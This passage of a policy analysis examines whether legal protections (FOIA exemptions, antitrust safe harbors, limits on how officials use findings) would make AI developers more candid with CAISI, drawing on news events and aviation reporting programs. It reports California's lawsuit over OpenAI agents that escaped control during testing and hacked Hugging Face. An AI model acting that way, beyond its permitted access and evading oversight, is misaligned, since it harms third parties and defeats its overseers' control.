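where B is the benefit of taking part, each p is the added probability of some harm, each c is what that harm would cost, and D is the cost of delaying the release. The benefit might include free expert testing, goodwill in Washington and more trust from customers.

Suppose two developers each expect a benefit of $20 million. All the figures here are invented, and only the way they combine matters.

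| Cost of taking part | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release under FOIA | 12% × $100m = $12m | 3% × $100m = $3m |
| Leak or theft | 2% × $100m = $2m | 2% × $100m = $2m |
| Private lawsuit | 1% × $200m = $2m | 1% × $200m = $2m |
| Regulation or retaliation | 1% × $300m = $3m | 4% × $300m = $12m |
| Delay | $5m | $5m |
| Total | $24m | $24m |

Both developers stay out, because $24 million is more than $20 million. If Congress exempted everything in a consultation from FOIA, the first developer's costs would fall to $12 million and it would join, but the second's would fall only to $21 million and it would still stay out. The second would join if Congress instead limited how officials could use the information, cutting the risk of regulation from 4 percent to 1 percent and the developer's costs to $15 million.

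The probabilities have to be the *added* risk from taking part. The second developer's 4 percent might come from a 7 percent chance of a damaging order if it joins and a 3 percent chance if it doesn't. If officials started punishing companies that refused, the chance of an order outside the program might rise to 8 percent. Joining would then reduce the risk by one percentage point, saving $3 million. The total cost would drop from $24 million to $9 million, and the developer would join without any new legal protection.

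A developer that stays in the program might still not be candid. Suppose telling CAISI about one bypass would bring $1 million worth of help in fixing it but raise the risk of a $300 million order by half a percentage point. The added risk has an expected cost of $1.5 million, which is more than the help is worth, so the developer would stay in the program but keep quiet about the bypass.

Real companies don't decide this neatly. In-house lawyers may give extra weight to the worst outcome, since they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a safer model. The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. If criminals use an unpatched flaw to shut down a hospital, the harm affects the developer only through lawsuits, regulation or lost business.

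### Lawyers' caution

The best-documented complaint is that company lawyers stop researchers at rival laboratories from talking to each other. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. Busy researchers may not even ask for approval if they know it requires a long review, and the process may be harder still for a startup with few lawyers.

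The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made a similar prediction in 2024. In a passage that Just Security quotes, it expected "risk-averse in-house legal teams" to block significant contact between ordinary employees unless there was official guidance or a safe harbor. The passage includes no count of blocked conversations.

In 2024, Anthropic told a Commerce Department agency that regulators should explain what safety coordination antitrust law permits, as Felstead notes. He argues that fear of antitrust enforcement can deter cooperation even if it has little legal basis. He also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models in 2025 because they feared regulators would object to closer cooperation. That is possible, but both companies also had a commercial reason not to show an unreleased product to their main rival.

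Much of this evidence is secondhand or comes from people with a stake in the answer. Nobody can check the off-the-record remarks, and developers benefit from an antitrust exemption whether or not they need one. The Just Security article recommends a bill that its authors helped shape, but it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

The antitrust agencies gave firmer support in their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which attributed companies' hesitation to the advice those companies had received. The agencies weren't asking for an exemption themselves, although they presumably learned of the problem from companies that wanted reassurance.

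This evidence also doesn't match the claim about consultations, because it concerns rivals talking to each other, and a developer talking to CAISI alone runs little antitrust risk. The complaints do show that lawyers at these companies can stop useful exchanges when the law is unclear, so it is reasonable to expect similar caution over a sensitive report to the government. But no public account identifies a developer that withheld a finding from CAISI because FOIA might expose it.

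### Firms that haven't seen the rules

Another worry is that companies that were not at the White House briefings of August 4, 2026, might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about the framework, according to people familiar with the meeting who spoke to Semafor. Earlier that day, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had said these companies could face "a complicated choice" about whether to opt in.

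These firms can't fill in the table, because a company that doesn't know who will read its submission, or whether an export-control official may act on it, has no good way to estimate the risk. Cautious lawyers would probably assume the worst. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, who had access to it.

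The problem here is too much secrecy about the government's rules. A stronger FOIA exemption would not fix that and might make it worse. Publishing the rules would help firms that don't know them more than any new protection for their submissions would, and it would do little harm to firms already taking part.

The report is still a prediction from unnamed people, and it names no company that stayed out for this reason. The number of companies affected could be small. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework anyway.

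### Why the largest developers joined anyway

Five leading developers had signed testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026, despite the gaps in the law. These developers have the most secrets to lose, so they would be the most likely to stay away if weak protection were enough to deter them. Companies that were already exchanging cyber threat information also seem to have largely kept doing so when CISA 2015 lapsed.

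Their signatures don't show that they found the protection adequate, because they had other reasons to sign. One is the testing itself, which has found flaws that the companies then fixed. Another is government business. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a supplier that refused federal security tests would have had to explain why. Contracts can't fully explain the decision to sign, since OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to testing in August 2024, almost a year before those awards.

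Political standing probably matters too. When CAISI announced the three newest agreements, the White House was considering an order to stop companies from interfering with the government's use of AI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the review was truly voluntary among the questions still open in late July.

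Anthropic's experience in June suggests that cooperating with the government may help a developer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on June 26 that weeks of negotiations had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. He let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations, and the department lifted the controls on both models four days later (*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI). Anthropic had also added new safeguards against the weakness that Amazon's researchers had found, so it is impossible to tell how much the promise of cooperation contributed. Other developers could still conclude that good relations with the department help.

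The pressure continued after the voluntary White House accord of September 29, in which six companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors. On December 3, officials met the companies to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

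OpenAI has already gone further with private evaluators. In November it gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Depending on the project, that could include source code, training data and partly trained versions of a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes this to political pressure. OpenAI's statement is milder and says the work also supports its commitments under the accord.

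These arrangements suggest that a developer will show outsiders a great deal under contract if it wants to. Developers may like them partly because FOIA doesn't ordinarily cover a private evaluator's files, and partly because the developer keeps control by choosing the evaluator and negotiating what it may see. OpenAI's openness therefore shouldn't be attributed to confidentiality alone.

One case from Britain is slight evidence against putting confidentiality first. Confidentiality agreements have more legal force there than in the United States, yet Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. American policy may have been the reason. Conner lists as an open question whether the federal framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

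### Investigations and lawsuits

Several of the things a developer has most reason to fear would happen even if no agency ever released a page to the public.

The FTC is the clearest example. It confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, in a probe it had opened that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The confirmation came one day after the companies signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Joining the administration's program did not protect them from its regulators.

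On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Together, these documents could support a deception claim against a company that told customers its safeguards were strong while its own records described a way past them. A report to CAISI would show when the company knew of the weakness.

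Secrecy law is of little help here. Documents that the FTC obtains by compulsory process in such investigations are already exempt from FOIA, so requests from journalists can hardly be the companies' main concern. CISA 2015 restricts how officials use a cyber threat indicator that a company shared, but it doesn't stop the FTC from demanding the company's own records of the same flaw. The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organizations. Axios didn't name them, but if they include evaluators, the evaluators could not refuse because of a confidentiality contract.

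Officials' overlapping jobs also make it harder for developers to be candid. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. A developer that complies is reporting to a body co-led by the head of the agency investigating it.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a lawyer might worry about sharing information with the government. The state sued on November 16 over the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company's agents escaped control during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control. That number now appears in the complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue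 AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. It also notes that not all of the 80 were successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations.

The gap between 27 and 80 fits the theory that a company will tell officials things it won't tell the public. It doesn't show that a promise of secrecy produced the larger number, because the attorney general was already investigating and had sent subpoenas. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the state is singling it out over something every major laboratory has experienced.

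Congress will also demand information. According to Lau and colleagues, the incoming Democratic majorities plan oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. After the election, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that someone would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. FOIA's exemptions wouldn't block congressional subpoenas.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Retaliation is a separate fear, and Anthropic has the strongest grounds for it. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). According to Fortune (2026), President Trump also used social media to order every federal agency to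 stop using Claude, but Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the order.

In August, Lin ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group, had filed briefs supporting Anthropic. But a week later a senior Pentagon official announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He may have meant a second designation under another statute, which Anthropic was fighting in the D.C. Circuit.

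The dispute was about how the military could use a product, and nothing suggests that it began with information from a safety test. It still matters to consultations because developers have to consider what officials might do with sensitive information if relations soured. A confidentiality clause wouldn't stop an agency from canceling contracts. The First Amendment gave Anthropic a remedy because the government had punished its speech, but a company that suffered after privately reporting a weak safeguard would find it harder to prove the same motive.

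Yet Anthropic kept taking part. It commented on the draft framework, signed the September accord and attended the December meeting. Fear of retaliation can push a company toward a program as well as away from it, if refusing seems riskier than joining. Keeping its own findings to itself might not have helped Anthropic avoid the June export controls either, because the report behind them reportedly came from Amazon.

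### Whether open-weight developers differ

Open-weight developers face different drawbacks and benefits, and at first they may have had no federal framework to join. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved". Others thought the exclusion might help them catch up because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles.

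An open-weight developer could still approach CAISI on its own. Testing before release is worth more to it in one respect, because it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. But the same fact gives it a reason to keep quiet. Officials can do most to restrict an open model before its release, so reporting a serious danger then carries the greatest risk of losing the launch. The regulation row in the table could easily be the largest for this developer. The FOIA row may matter less to it than to a closed developer, since it probably has less money to lose if someone publishes a bypass after release.

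Many open-weight developers are also smaller, with fewer lawyers and less influence in Washington. No startups belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they can't rely on its sharing agreement either. American confidentiality rules would do even less to attract Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies whose open models most worry US officials. All of this is inference, because nobody seems to have measured how open-weight developers respond to stronger protection.

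### What happened in aviation

Aviation has much better evidence on whether protection encourages people to report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could fly. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

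The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA can't discipline pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way.

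NASA has since received more than two million reports, but that total can't show how many pilots would have reported without protection. Denmark provides a before-and-after comparison. In 2001 its parliament made air traffic reports confidential, exempted them from the country's freedom of information law and protected most people who filed them from punishment. Air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after it, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an aviation safety group.

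So legal protection can greatly increase candor. The Danish figures can't separate the effects of secrecy and immunity, because the new law introduced both at once and also made reporting compulsory. America's decision to move the reports from the FAA to NASA suggests that fear of punishment was a large part of the problem. For AI, that favors limiting how officials can use findings and having developers share information with a body that has no enforcement role. CAISI has no power to punish developers, but it belongs to the department that imposed the June export controls, and its staff have reportedly been asked to report informally to the White House.

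Other parts of the comparison with aviation fit AI developers poorly. Pilots and controllers are individuals who file many reports, mostly about small errors, and filing one rarely delays a flight. An AI developer has a few serious findings, any of which could delay a product worth billions of dollars. The American protections also exclude accidents and crimes, but a developer would most want immunity for the AI equivalents of these.

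NASA can publish its reports with the names removed, and pilots who read about a confusing runway are less likely to repeat the reporter's mistake. Publishing a working bypass of a model's safeguards would help attackers, so a reporting program for AI would have to keep both the finding and its source secret. Removing the company's name might not hide its identity anyway when only a handful of companies could have built the model.
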